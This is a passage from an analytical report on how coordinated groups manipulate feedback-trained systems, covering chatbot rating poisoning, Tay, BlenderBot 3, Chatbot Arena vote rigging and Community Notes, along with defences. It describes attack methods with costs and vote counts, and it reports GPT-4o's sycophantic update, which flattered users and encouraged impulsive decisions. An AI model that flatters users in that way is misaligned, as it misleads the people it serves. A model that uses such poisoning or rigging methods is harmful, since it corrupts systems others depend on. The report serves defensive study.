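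Hillel and colleagues similarly found that with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% when no ratings were planted. They suggest that the ordinary ratings barely interfere with the planted ones because the ordinary ratings are about other things.

Theoretical work suggests the opposite. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier analysis of offline RLHF by Nika and colleagues (2025) found that the number of comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. The lower limit on label flips can grow in the same way. G is the sum of the pushes from all the honest comparisons, so if twice as many of them oppose the attacker's target, G roughly doubles, and so does the lower limit.

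These findings are compatible if, as with the rare songs in the playlist experiment, what matters is how much honest data bears on the same question. A backdoor trigger may appear nowhere in the clean text, so adding more clean text does nothing to contradict it. For a rare signal, multiplying the sufficient group share from the bound of Hardt and colleagues by the total number of records gives approximately:

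sufficient number of planted records ≈ C × honest records with the same mark / (1 − S*)

The number of planted records needed does not depend on the total size of the dataset. With C = 1 and a target success rate of 90%, the group needs about ten planted records for every honest one that carries the mark. If a topic attracts three honest ratings a month, the group would need 30 planted ones, and if it attracts 3,000, the group would need 30,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because a chatbot's answers also depend on its earlier training.

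The near-constant number therefore probably carries over to ratings on obscure topics, but not to popular topics or to a chatbot's general tone. Even on obscure topics there is reason for caution, because an attacker in pretraining writes the planted documents, whereas a rater depends on what the model produces. The open-ended tests by Hillel and colleagues needed thousands of planted ratings to get a weak effect on an invented fact that no honest user had rated. The model's existing knowledge can limit a group's influence even when other users' ratings don't counteract it.

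Popularity protects a service if its developer trains on a random sample of fixed size. Suppose the developer draws a million ratings from a log of 10 million. A group that wants 100 planted ratings in the training data has to submit about 1,000. If the log grows to 100 million and the developer still draws a million, the group has to submit about 10,000, which is the same share of the log. A developer that trains on every rating doesn't get this protection.

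### How far the experiments are from a public chatbot

The models in these experiments are smaller than leading commercial ones, except in the test of whether a model would produce the false answer, which included a system as advanced as GPT-5. Size alone may offer little protection, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to poison a model did not increase with model size, up to 13 billion parameters. But none of the experiments measured how a frontier model's answers change after training on coordinated ratings.

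The experiments often plant a much larger share of the feedback than a small group could. In the earlier accordion example, twenty accounts supplied 0.2% of all ratings. To reach the 10% used in Hillel and colleagues' main experiment, the group would need to add about 1,100 ratings a day to the 10,000 from other users. The test with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 is closer to what a small group might manage, but it measures only which of two options the model picks.

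Commercial systems also have filters and other training signals that most of these tests lack. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate companies' safeguards, and their model learned only from ratings during that stage. Meta, by contrast, combined hearts with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. Sun and colleagues included basic quality filters, but their planted code passed them. Hillel and colleagues set no limit on ratings per account, so one person could have supplied all 200 planted ratings in their main experiment.

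Finally, simulated users are more consistent than real ones. The minority in the therapy conversations followed instructions about what to reward, while real people change their minds, and most never press the feedback button. Williams and colleagues argue that the result still matters if a small fraction of real users give such feedback, which seems plausible.

Real users would also react to the changed model, but apart from the work of Williams and colleagues, these experiments mostly leave such reactions out. If an update made a chatbot report a stock market crash that never happened, many people would notice and rate the answer down, which could undo the planted effect in the next round of training. But insecure code usually runs without visible problems, so users might accept it, and a system that counts accepted suggestions as approval would reinforce it.

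## AI systems in public use that learned from their users

The experiments do not show whether a coordinated group has ever steered a model in public use through ratings. Confirming such a case would require evidence that the accounts acted together, that developers trained on their ratings, and that other users got different answers as a result. Microsoft's Tay, Meta's BlenderBot 3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard each illustrate part of this process, but none is a confirmed case.

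### Tay: a coordinated group, but unclear learning

In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 that imitated the way young Americans talk. It began posting racist messages within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours, as the BBC's *Tay* reports, and deleted as many as 96,000 of its tweets. That number indicates how much Tay wrote, not how much of it was offensive.

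Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised that Friday and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. A day earlier, a Microsoft spokesperson had told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Microsoft could see the accounts and messages, so its statements are evidence of coordination. But it had a motive to blame outsiders, and it didn't say how many people took part. Once word spread that Tay would say shocking things, others may have joined in without coordinating.

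The group's effect on Tay is less clear. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), people produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat their words. A program can repeat text without learning anything. The repeated text still reached strangers because Tay posted it publicly, whereas a private chatbot would have shown it only to the person who asked.

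Tay also wrote offensive tweets of its own. It may have learned offensive language from users after launch, which would fit Microsoft's description of a bot designed to learn from people. But the text Microsoft used to build Tay could also have contained such language, or users could have drawn it out with leading questions in the same conversation. New accounts could have tested this by asking Tay the same neutral questions before and after the campaign. If the later answers were more offensive, the campaign would probably have changed the bot for everyone. Lee's apology includes no such comparison, and Microsoft did not disclose the exact vulnerability.

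Tay is therefore good evidence that a group can make a public chatbot fail within a day, but weak evidence that a group can retrain one. The users influenced Tay by writing to it, so it is also not a case of manipulation through ratings.

### BlenderBot 3: many unhelpful users, no known group

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the US public in 2022, intending to improve it with data from its conversations. In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to learn from cooperative users ("helpers") while ignoring careless or malicious ones ("trolls").

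The main test used a classifier with 128 million parameters instead of the chatbot. The classifier learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones using 200 messages labelled by simulated users. Each user supplied about ten messages, so the training set represented roughly 20 people. Half were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The standard trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

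To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into several parts. They trained a model on all parts except one, let it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this until every message had a prediction. They could then remove single messages whose label contradicted the prediction, remove everything from users with too many contradictions, or do both. A fourth method gave each message a score:

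score = α × trust in this message + (1 − α) × average trust in the same user's other messages

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers tuned (it is unrelated to group share), and trust is the probability that the model assigned to the user's label. Suppose a message has a trust of 0.6, but the user's other messages average only 0.2. With α = 0.5, the score is 0.4. If the cut-off is 0.5, the message is removed because the low trust in the user's other messages pulls its score down.

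The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. Random guessing would give 50%, and training on helpers alone gave 4%. The last column covers what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who write only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label them all safe.

| Treatment of the training data | Standard trolls | Gaslight trolls |
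|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 12% | 28% |
| Remove messages with a low combined score | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data with perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

Considering both the user and the message helped against standard trolls. Removing whole users was not precise enough on its own, because even these trolls labelled a fifth of their messages correctly. The best method caught 83% of the bad examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were good.

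All these filters made matters worse when the users were gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. A group that supplies nearly all the ratings on a rare topic might defeat the filter in the same way. In the accordion example, the model that checks the group's ratings would have learned about accordion repair mostly from the group, so it would tend to agree with those ratings. The study did not test such a small group. Its trolls made up half of all users, and they shared a habit of mislabelling but had no common target.

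The researchers also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers read a subset and judged 31% of the human messages to be poor, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. About 42% of these, or 13% of the human messages reviewed, were rude or inappropriate. For a closer test, three reviewers labelled each of 527 messages from 81 conversations. A score that included the user's other messages identified the bad ones better than a score based on each message alone.

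These figures show that a chatbot open to the public collects a lot of bad data even without an organised campaign. The researchers tested how well they could detect bad messages but did not retrain BlenderBot 3 on them, so the figures don't show how that data affected the chatbot. They also did not study whether errors build up over repeated rounds of learning. The same proportions may not apply elsewhere, since Ju and colleagues point out that users of Tay and of XiaoIce, another Microsoft chatbot, behaved differently.

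### GPT-4o: ratings moved a model without a group

The best-documented case of ratings changing a widely used model involved no coordinated group. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

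OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its second account, published on 2 May, OpenAI says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further towards agreement.

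This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the change the ratings caused. The two accounts also leave some doubt about what was new. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a normal part of OpenAI's training, while the second presents the reward signal as an addition. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly. In comments collected in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe took this to be the first time the company had used such an additional reward, and said that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

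OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to rely on the good test and trial results. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of judgement that had helped cause the problem, and if people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in a trial too.

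By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when trial results are good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and explain even small updates more fully.

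OpenAI also planned an optional early testing phase for users who want to give direct feedback. More testers could help OpenAI notice faults that its staff miss. However, members of a coordinated group could volunteer for this phase, whereas they can't choose to join a trial whose participants are picked at random. The size of this risk depends on how OpenAI selects the volunteers and uses their comments.

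The update affected the model's general tone because many ordinary users preferred agreement. A small group would not have the advantage of such a common preference. The case therefore confirms that ratings can help change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, but it doesn't show how few raters would be enough. A group that changed only the answers on an obscure topic might escape notice for longer than the few days this update lasted.

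### Chatbot Arena: votes that change a ranking

Votes on AI models can also have an effect when they aren't used for training. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a website where a visitor enters a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names after the vote and uses the votes to rank the models. Developers advertise high positions, and people use the ranking to choose a chatbot.

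The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, whose formula developers also use to train reward models. It gives each model a rating that best explains the recorded wins and losses. On the scale that Arena uses:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of the time. If two models have almost the same rating, a few extra wins can reverse their order.

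To promote a model, a group first has to recognise it, since the site hides the names until after the vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) found that, with well-chosen questions, a simple classifier that counted the words in an answer could identify most target models with more than 95% accuracy. Huang and colleagues then simulated an attack on a copy of Arena's records, which contained about 1.7 million votes. The attacker voted only when it recognised the target model and otherwise moved on to another pair. The table therefore gives both the votes and the interactions, which are all the questions the attacker had to submit.

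| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Even the 3,127 votes are only about 0.2% of the total. Huang and colleagues say that moving a model one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their results, moving the fourth-ranked model up to third took 1,236 and moving the third-ranked model down to fourth took 3,125. The third-ranked model's rating was harder to shift because it already had 77,509 votes, far more than the models ranked next to it.

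*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can raise a target model's rating even by voting in matchups that don't include it. A model's rating depends partly on the strength of the models it has beaten. If the target has often beaten model B, votes that make B look stronger also raise the target's rating. In a simulation with 20,000 new votes, an attacker who voted only for the target raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every vote strategically raised it by about ten.

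These results assume that the attacker knows every model's identity. In several of the tests, the target started at around 92nd of 129 places, so a ten-place gain shouldn't be expected near the top. Min and colleagues count every pair the attacker sees as a vote, so their 20,000 votes are comparable with Huang and colleagues' interactions, not with the much smaller number of votes in the table. Their claim that "hundreds" of votes can improve a rank refers to smaller gains.

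*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on a smaller public set of about 100,000 Arena votes for 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes, and adding up to 10,000 votes raised a model by at most 20 places. A live leaderboard with more votes would require more manipulation. The researchers also raised a model's rank by adding copies of other models, or by asking questions only in a language the target model handled well. Combining these methods raised a model by up to 45 places.

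Choosing a language to favor a model is hard to classify as cheating. A group could ask all its questions in Amharic and honestly vote for the better answer each time, and a model good at Amharic would still rise. Ethiopian users acting without a plan would have the same effect, and no one could tell from the votes alone which had happened.

A ranking can also be fragile without any attack. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, that was two votes out of 57,477, and in both the leader had lost to a much weaker model. The researchers searched for the two votes whose removal would matter most, and an attacker can't normally delete other people's votes. The result mainly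 shows that the top two models were nearly tied, which is when a small group of voters has the best chance of changing the order.

### What it costs to rig the votes

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as:

total cost = accounts needed × price per account + interactions × cost per interaction + cost of building the classifier

The classifier cost about $440, which would be almost the entire cost of an attack if the site had no protection. If the site allowed each account 100 interactions in total, moving a model from fifth to fourth place would take 180 accounts. At ten cents per phone verification, roughly the average in the Cambridge index for several large platforms, the accounts would add only $18. Real accounts may cost more, but a login requirement alone would probably not deter a determined group.

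Measures that make each interaction expensive could work better. If Arena ignored questions that someone had already used, the attacker would need a new question and a newly trained classifier for each interaction, at about $2.20. The 18,000 interactions would then cost almost $40,000. This would protect much less against a company promoting its own model, because the company could record its model's answers or hide a recognisable pattern in them.

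Arena already had bot protection, activity limits and detection of suspicious users when Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024. It worked with them on further measures, including login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots. In the paper, published in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. Arena has the best view of the data, but it could have missed some attempts, and its statement doesn't cover later years.

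Detection has limits too. Min and colleagues found that suspending accounts that kept giving the same response removed 80% of the gain from one crude method. Comparing an account's votes with those of ordinary users caught other methods, but not attackers who imitated ordinary voting. They also tried discarding votes for a model that was expected to lose based on past results. At the strictest setting, the two more efficient methods still gained six and seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

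### From the leaderboard to the model

These rigged votes change a public ranking directly, but they can change a model only if a developer trains on them. Developers can do so because Arena has published some of its votes, including the 100,000 that Fleisig and colleagues used. A developer who trained on such a dataset would face the same risk that *Best-of-Venom* tested with poisoned public comparisons, although Arena voters can only choose between answers that the models wrote.

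Votes can also influence which model people get even if no model is trained on them. Fleisig and colleagues cite work by Singh and colleagues on companies that test models on Arena before releasing them. If a company tests several versions and releases the one with the best score, a group that can recognise its preferred version could influence the choice by voting for it. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that developers may reuse questions from sites like Arena to test new models. If a group had filled the site with questions that suited one model, similar models would have an advantage in those tests, even if nobody reused the group's votes.

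## Limiting a small group's influence and testing the limits

Operators usually have no record of why somebody gave a rating or cast a vote, so most defences limit what a small number of accounts can do, whatever their motives. Operators can make accounts harder to create, cap how much each one changes, combine ratings in ways that limit the effect of extreme ones, look for accounts that act together, or wait for more evidence. All of these measures also burden honest users, so operators need to test how much protection they provide.

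### Making accounts costly

One phone verification for X costs about 10 cents, according to the Cambridge index. To rate notes in Community Notes, its system for adding corrections to misleading posts, X requires a phone number from a trusted carrier, which costs about $3 a month according to *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). A group with 1,000 accounts would therefore pay about $3,000 a month to rate notes, compared with about $100 once for basic verification.

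Higher account prices raise costs for someone who needs many new accounts, but they hardly affect fans who already have them. An organiser can also spread the cost by using the same accounts for several campaigns. Stricter identity checks keep out honest people too, as Selvam and colleagues point out. If ten accounts are enough to change a result, the group pays only $30, so a price helps little unless the operator also limits what ten accounts can do.

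### Influence that accounts have to earn

The simplest limit applies equally to every account, such as one rating per item. In 2007, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami of the University of Michigan proposed the influence limiter, in which an account starts with almost no influence and earns more by predicting well. They summarise the idea and its limits in a 2008 letter, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*.

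The method keeps a separate record for each person who receives recommendations. When an account rates a film, the system notes how much that rating changed the prediction for, say, Maria. Once Maria rates the film herself, the system can work out whether the change brought the prediction closer to her opinion or moved it further away. The account gains credit for any error it removed and loses credit for any error it added. This credit limits the harm its next rating can do:

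greatest possible harm ≤ c/n + error removed so far − error added so far

Here n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand, and c is the total damage the operator will accept from them.

Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and Maria's rating. The prediction for a film is 0.5, and a new account's rating would raise it to 0.9. If Maria then gave the film 0, the error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25. With n = 1,000 and c = 1, a new account may add at most 0.001 to the error, so the system lets its rating raise the prediction only to about 0.501. An account that has already reduced the error by 0.2 could raise the prediction to about 0.67.

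A thousand fake accounts can therefore add at most 1 to Maria's total error, as much as one completely wrong prediction. Resnick and Sami prove this without assuming anything about how many raters are honest. An account that repeats others' ratings gains no credit, because its ratings don't change the prediction. An account can build up credit with good ratings and then use it to submit a false one, but by then the good ratings have helped Maria almost as much as the false one hurts her.

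This protection makes the system ignore much of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami show that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. With c = 1, that logarithm is 6.9 for 1,000 fake accounts and 13.8 for a million, so protecting against a thousand times as many accounts roughly doubles the limit on the loss. No equally robust method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, because an account that guesses at random can look like a good judge for a while. It follows that no useful recommender can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, which is a reason to keep accounts hard to create even where influence is limited.

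The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction, not the effect of a false rating on how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious gap. The method also counts only wrong predictions as damage, so if fans push a song and new listeners like it, the fans gain influence.

New users pose a difficulty because no account can earn influence over the predictions made for them until they have rated something. Resnick and Sami allow the target to be a group of people who all get the same recommendations. An operator could therefore treat new users as one group, and accounts could earn influence over predictions for later newcomers through their record with earlier ones.

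Others have looked for mathematical guarantees. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, describe defending without them as a cat-and-mouse game between new attacks and new defences. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* presents a protocol for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious member, and the loss per user doesn't depend on the size of the community.

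### Means and medians

A small group's influence also depends on how the system combines ratings. Suppose a film has 100 honest ratings, 20 for each score from 1 to 5 stars. The mean and the median (the middle value when the ratings are in order) are both 3. Ten coordinated 5-star ratings raise the mean to 350/110, or about 3.18, but leave the median at 3.

With only five honest ratings that average 3, the same ten accounts raise the mean to 4.33 (65/15) and the median to 5. Because the ten accounts supply most of the ratings, they control both figures, and the median ends up further from honest opinion than the mean. A median can also jump when opinion is divided. If 50 people gave the film 1 star and 50 gave it 5, ten more 5-star ratings would move the median from 3 to 5.

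Medians are little use for likes, because most viewers don't press the button and the median is zero for nearly every item. Smoothing works for both likes and ratings. If the system adds twenty imaginary 3-star ratings to the film with five honest ones, the group can raise the mean only to 3.57. But an excellent new film with five honest 5-star ratings would score only 3.4.

### "Not Interested" reports and a shared threshold

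Systems that protect users from unwanted content can give coordinated groups a new kind of influence. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, studied recommenders that promise to keep such content below a set level. The system predicts how likely each user is to press "Not Interested" on each item and filters out items above a threshold. To set the threshold, it uses past interactions from a calibration set of users and calculates the risk, which is the average share of recommended items that they reported. It then filters just strictly enough to satisfy:

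(Q × measured risk + 1) / (Q + 1) ≤ risk limit

Q is the number of users in the calibration set. When Q is large, the condition means that the measured risk must stay within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 2% and honest users report 1.5% of what they see. If a coordinated group makes up 1% of users and reports everything, the result is:

measured risk = 0.99 × 1.5% + 0.01 × 100% = about 2.5%

The system now has to filter more, for everyone. If the group goes on reporting everything it sees, it alone contributes 1 percentage point, so the risk for honest users has to fall to about 1%. If the group made up 2% of users, honest users' risk would have to fall to zero. De Toni and colleagues prove the general version:

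risk for honest users ≤ risk limit − [K / (Q + 1)] × risk measured for the group

K is the number of group members in the calibration set, and the bound can't go below zero. The group therefore strengthens the guarantee for honest users, who see even less unwanted content than the platform intended. But their recommendations get worse, because the system fills the gaps with safe items they have already seen.

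De Toni and colleagues measured this loss offline with data from Kuaishou, a large video platform. Reports are so rare there, at about 0.002% per user, that a few users who report often stand out. The researchers had between 0.1% and 1% of the users in the calibration set report 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the videos they saw. They then scored other users' recommendations on recall, the share of relevant videos that appear in the first 20 places, and nDCG, which also gives more credit for placing relevant videos near the top.

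In the worst case, a group of 40 users, 1% of the total, cut nDCG for the others by 20% while reporting no more than 1% of the videos they saw. That group reported the videos with the lowest predicted risk, which the filter removes last. Outsiders normally can't see those predictions. When 0.2% of users reported 10% of the videos they saw, nDCG fell by about 10% if they knew the predictions and by about 2% if they chose videos with many likes. Recall fell by about 60% and 10%, respectively. At lower reporting rates, groups that didn't know the predictions had little effect.

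De Toni and colleagues' formula subtracts the new score from the old one without dividing by the old one, so the percentage losses seem to be points on a 100-point scale, and the relative losses would be larger. Repetition is easier to interpret. With a group of 1% that knew the predictions and reported 10% of its videos, up to 80% of the recommendations were videos that the user had seen before.

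However, the group could not suppress a category of its choice. Reporting every video with a certain tag reduced that category's exposure no more than reporting the same number of videos at random, because the threshold depends on the number of reports, not on which videos were reported. This result applies only to the filter, since the researchers never retrained the ranking model. A platform that also trains its ranking model on "Not Interested" reports would have to test suppression separately.

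De Toni and colleagues counter this by calculating a separate threshold for each user, so that a report affects only the person who made it. Under the strongest attack by 1% of users, this improved nDCG by 0.3 and recall by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and removed about 99% of the repeated videos. Part of the gain probably comes from personalisation itself. Most people report so little that their own filter has to replace only one or two videos in a list of 20.

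New users are again difficult to handle, because the condition, when applied to a single user, contains the term 1/(Q + 1), where Q is now the number of her recorded interactions. With a limit of 2%, she needs at least 49 interactions to satisfy the condition, even if she has never reported anything. De Toni and colleagues suggest initially giving new users a preset tolerance or the tolerance of similar or socially connected users. A preset tolerance is safer against manipulation, because a group could try to get its own accounts treated as the similar users.

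### Ratings that need agreement across a divide

Community Notes uses a rule designed to make support from one side insufficient. Contributors write notes for posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X then fits a latent-factor model of the kind that recommenders use:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's position × note's position)

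The positions lie on a single scale, which in practice mostly reflects political orientation. If only people on one side like a note, the model attributes their ratings to the match between their positions and the note's, and the note's score stays low. The score rises when people with opposing positions find the note helpful. X normally shows a note to everybody only if its score is above 0.40.

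A rater's position depends only on past ratings, so one party could build accounts that seem to disagree and then have them all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues simulated this with X's published code and data, which included 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes up to January 2025. They gave each of 100 artificial accounts a history of 100 ratings, and the accounts ended up spread across positions from −0.4 to 0.4.

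The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would lift each recent note above the threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores if accounts could be anywhere between −1 and 1, and for up to 7.0% if they stayed within the range that the simulated accounts actually reached. None of the worst notes, those with scores below −0.05, could be lifted with fewer than ten. The calculation leaves out the additional ratings that a note attracts from real contributors once it is public, which may cause it to lose its status again.

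A rating can even move a note's score in the wrong direction. If the raters' positions are held fixed, the score is essentially the height of a straight line, fitted to the ratings, at the centre of the scale. If raters at −0.5 all give 1 and somebody at −1 gives 0, the line reaches 2 at the centre. The real algorithm damps such extremes, but Selvam and colleagues show that a "Not Helpful" rating can still raise a note's score.

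They estimate the cost of manipulating one note as:

cost = model training + ratings needed × (accounts per rating × price per account + cost of casting a rating)

Training costs almost nothing. Ten ratings, each from a separate account, cost $30.50 in total, at $3 per account and 5 cents per rating. In response, X now also scores each note using only the ratings it requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, a group would need about 100 accounts for each rating it wanted in the sample, and the cost of ten ratings would rise to about $3,000.

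When raters choose what to rate, ten accounts may be enough for a group to succeed on a platform of any size. If the platform instead picks raters at random, the group needs to make up a certain share of all raters, as in the staged feed that tested videos on a random audience.

X also looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, checks scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. A group with accounts on both sides already meets the last requirement, but reusing those accounts makes them easier to notice. Selvam and colleagues tested the core formula without these safeguards, so their percentages don't show how often manipulation would succeed on X. The hundredfold increase in cost comes from their formula, not from a trial. Several of them work on Community Notes, so they know the system well but also have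 an interest in its reputation.

A group may instead want to stop accurate notes from appearing. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. When about 20% of the raters voted down every helpful note that leaned one way, none of those notes appeared, while notes that leaned the other way were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly by political side, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

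X's filter for unreliable raters removes people whose ratings match the final decisions less than two-thirds of the time. In the simulation, it worked against small numbers of bad raters. In a test where bad raters voted down all helpful notes, it failed once they made up about 12% of all raters, because by then their votes had changed the decisions that the filter used to judge them.

The findings about a group of ten and a group of 5% are compatible, because the first group lifts one selected note and the second censors a whole class of notes. Truong and colleagues also had to assume how raters would behave. In their more realistic simulations, requiring agreement left at least 30% of helpful notes unpublished, even with no bad raters.

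As the group grew in the simulation, the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20% to 1%, while the share of other notes rose slightly. Operators could treat this pattern as a warning sign, but they would need to know which notes belong together. The algorithm's own estimate of a note's leaning can be poor, so Truong and colleagues recommend an independent way to classify notes.

### Detecting accounts that act together

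Another approach is to look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US presidential election. A 2025 preprint by Luceri and colleagues describes the method in detail, using 793,000 videos that 238,000 accounts posted in August and September 2024.

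For each kind of behaviour, the researchers linked accounts to what they had done, such as using a particular sequence of hashtags or posting within a particular five-minute period. They gave less weight to things that many accounts did, because sharing a rare sequence of hashtags is better evidence of coordination than sharing a popular one. They then calculated how similar each pair of accounts was and kept only the accounts most strongly connected to others, typically the top 2%. For posting times, where coincidences are common, they first discarded all but the strongest 0.5% of links. Finally, they reviewed the remaining accounts by hand.

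In August, identical hashtag sequences revealed 68 accounts whose names all began with the same candidate's name. The accounts posted within five minutes of one another, often with the same videos, and one sequence appeared in 624 descriptions. Shared web links revealed 16 accounts that advertised a film about another candidate. Posting times revealed more accounts in this second group, along with accounts that sold merchandise to supporters of both parties. TikTok seems to have removed only a small fraction of the suspicious accounts.

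Other kinds of similarity mostly turned up ordinary partisans. Accounts that often replied to political comments with videos had the same views and opponents, but they didn't post at the same times or share material. People who commented on the same news video used similar words because they were reacting to the same thing. Comparing spoken text didn't help either, because many users had included the same clips from speeches.

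*Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after trying a related approach on TikTok videos from Germany around the European Parliament elections. The largest networks formed around behaviour that TikTok encourages, and the method probably picked up many people who had not coordinated at all. Fans who post the same song with the artist's hashtag on release day and protesters who agree on a slogan would also look suspicious. They may well be coordinated, but they are not fake or necessarily deceptive.

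Luceri and colleagues chose strict thresholds to avoid such mistakes and accepted that they would miss weaker groups. They had no list of the truly coordinated accounts, so they could not calculate how often the method was wrong. Even a good detector makes many mistakes when coordination is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts are coordinated, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 900 coordinated accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about one in twelve flagged accounts belongs to the group.

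That is too unreliable for suspending people, but it may be enough for a milder response. X recalculates some notes' scores without suspicious ratings and checks whether they change much. A music service could do the same with a song's rank and hold back extra promotion if the rank depends on flagged accounts. The fans would keep their accounts, and the song could still rise once other listeners liked it.

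Both TikTok studies used public posts. A group that only watches and likes videos leaves few public traces, so the platform has to look for such a group in its private logs.

### Waiting for more evidence

As with batch updates, a delay helps only if honest signals arrive in the meantime. Suppose a group gives a new video 20 views at once. If the video gets 50 honest views an hour, the group's share of views falls from 29% after one hour to 1.6% after a day. If it gets one honest view an hour, the group still accounts for 45% after a day. An operator should therefore wait for a minimum number of independent views rather than for a fixed time.

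Community Notes similarly gathers more ratings for some notes before it shows them. But delay makes a service that responds to news less useful. Truong and colleagues cite research in which published notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most people who would see a post have already seen it.

An operator can also release a new ranking in stages, starting with, for example, a random 1% of users. Staff can then check which items gained most and which accounts supported them before the change reaches everyone else. The choice of ranking rule also matters. In CoSimRec, the same group's exposure lift on the music data ranged from 0 to 0.47 depending on the rule.

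### Limits for AI models trained on ratings

Developers can adapt most of these ideas to chatbots but still have to test them on a commercial system. A cap on ratings per account should apply to each topic, because a cap on the daily total didn't restrain the twenty accounts that asked about accordion repair. Developers could also use the combined user and message score that Ju and colleagues tested for BlenderBot 3, but it failed when the bad examples were hard to recognise.

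Asking for ratings at random, as X does with notes, might help more. In the accordion example, the group left 600 ratings in a month and other users left three. If honest users rate one answer in 1,000, those three ratings came from about 3,000 answers. Suppose the developer ignores volunteered ratings and asks for one after a random 1% of answers. The group gets about six requests and honest users about 30. If the group always responds and one in five honest users does, each side supplies six ratings, and the group's share drops from 99.5% to 50%. The group could ask more questions to get more requests, so the developer would still need a cap.

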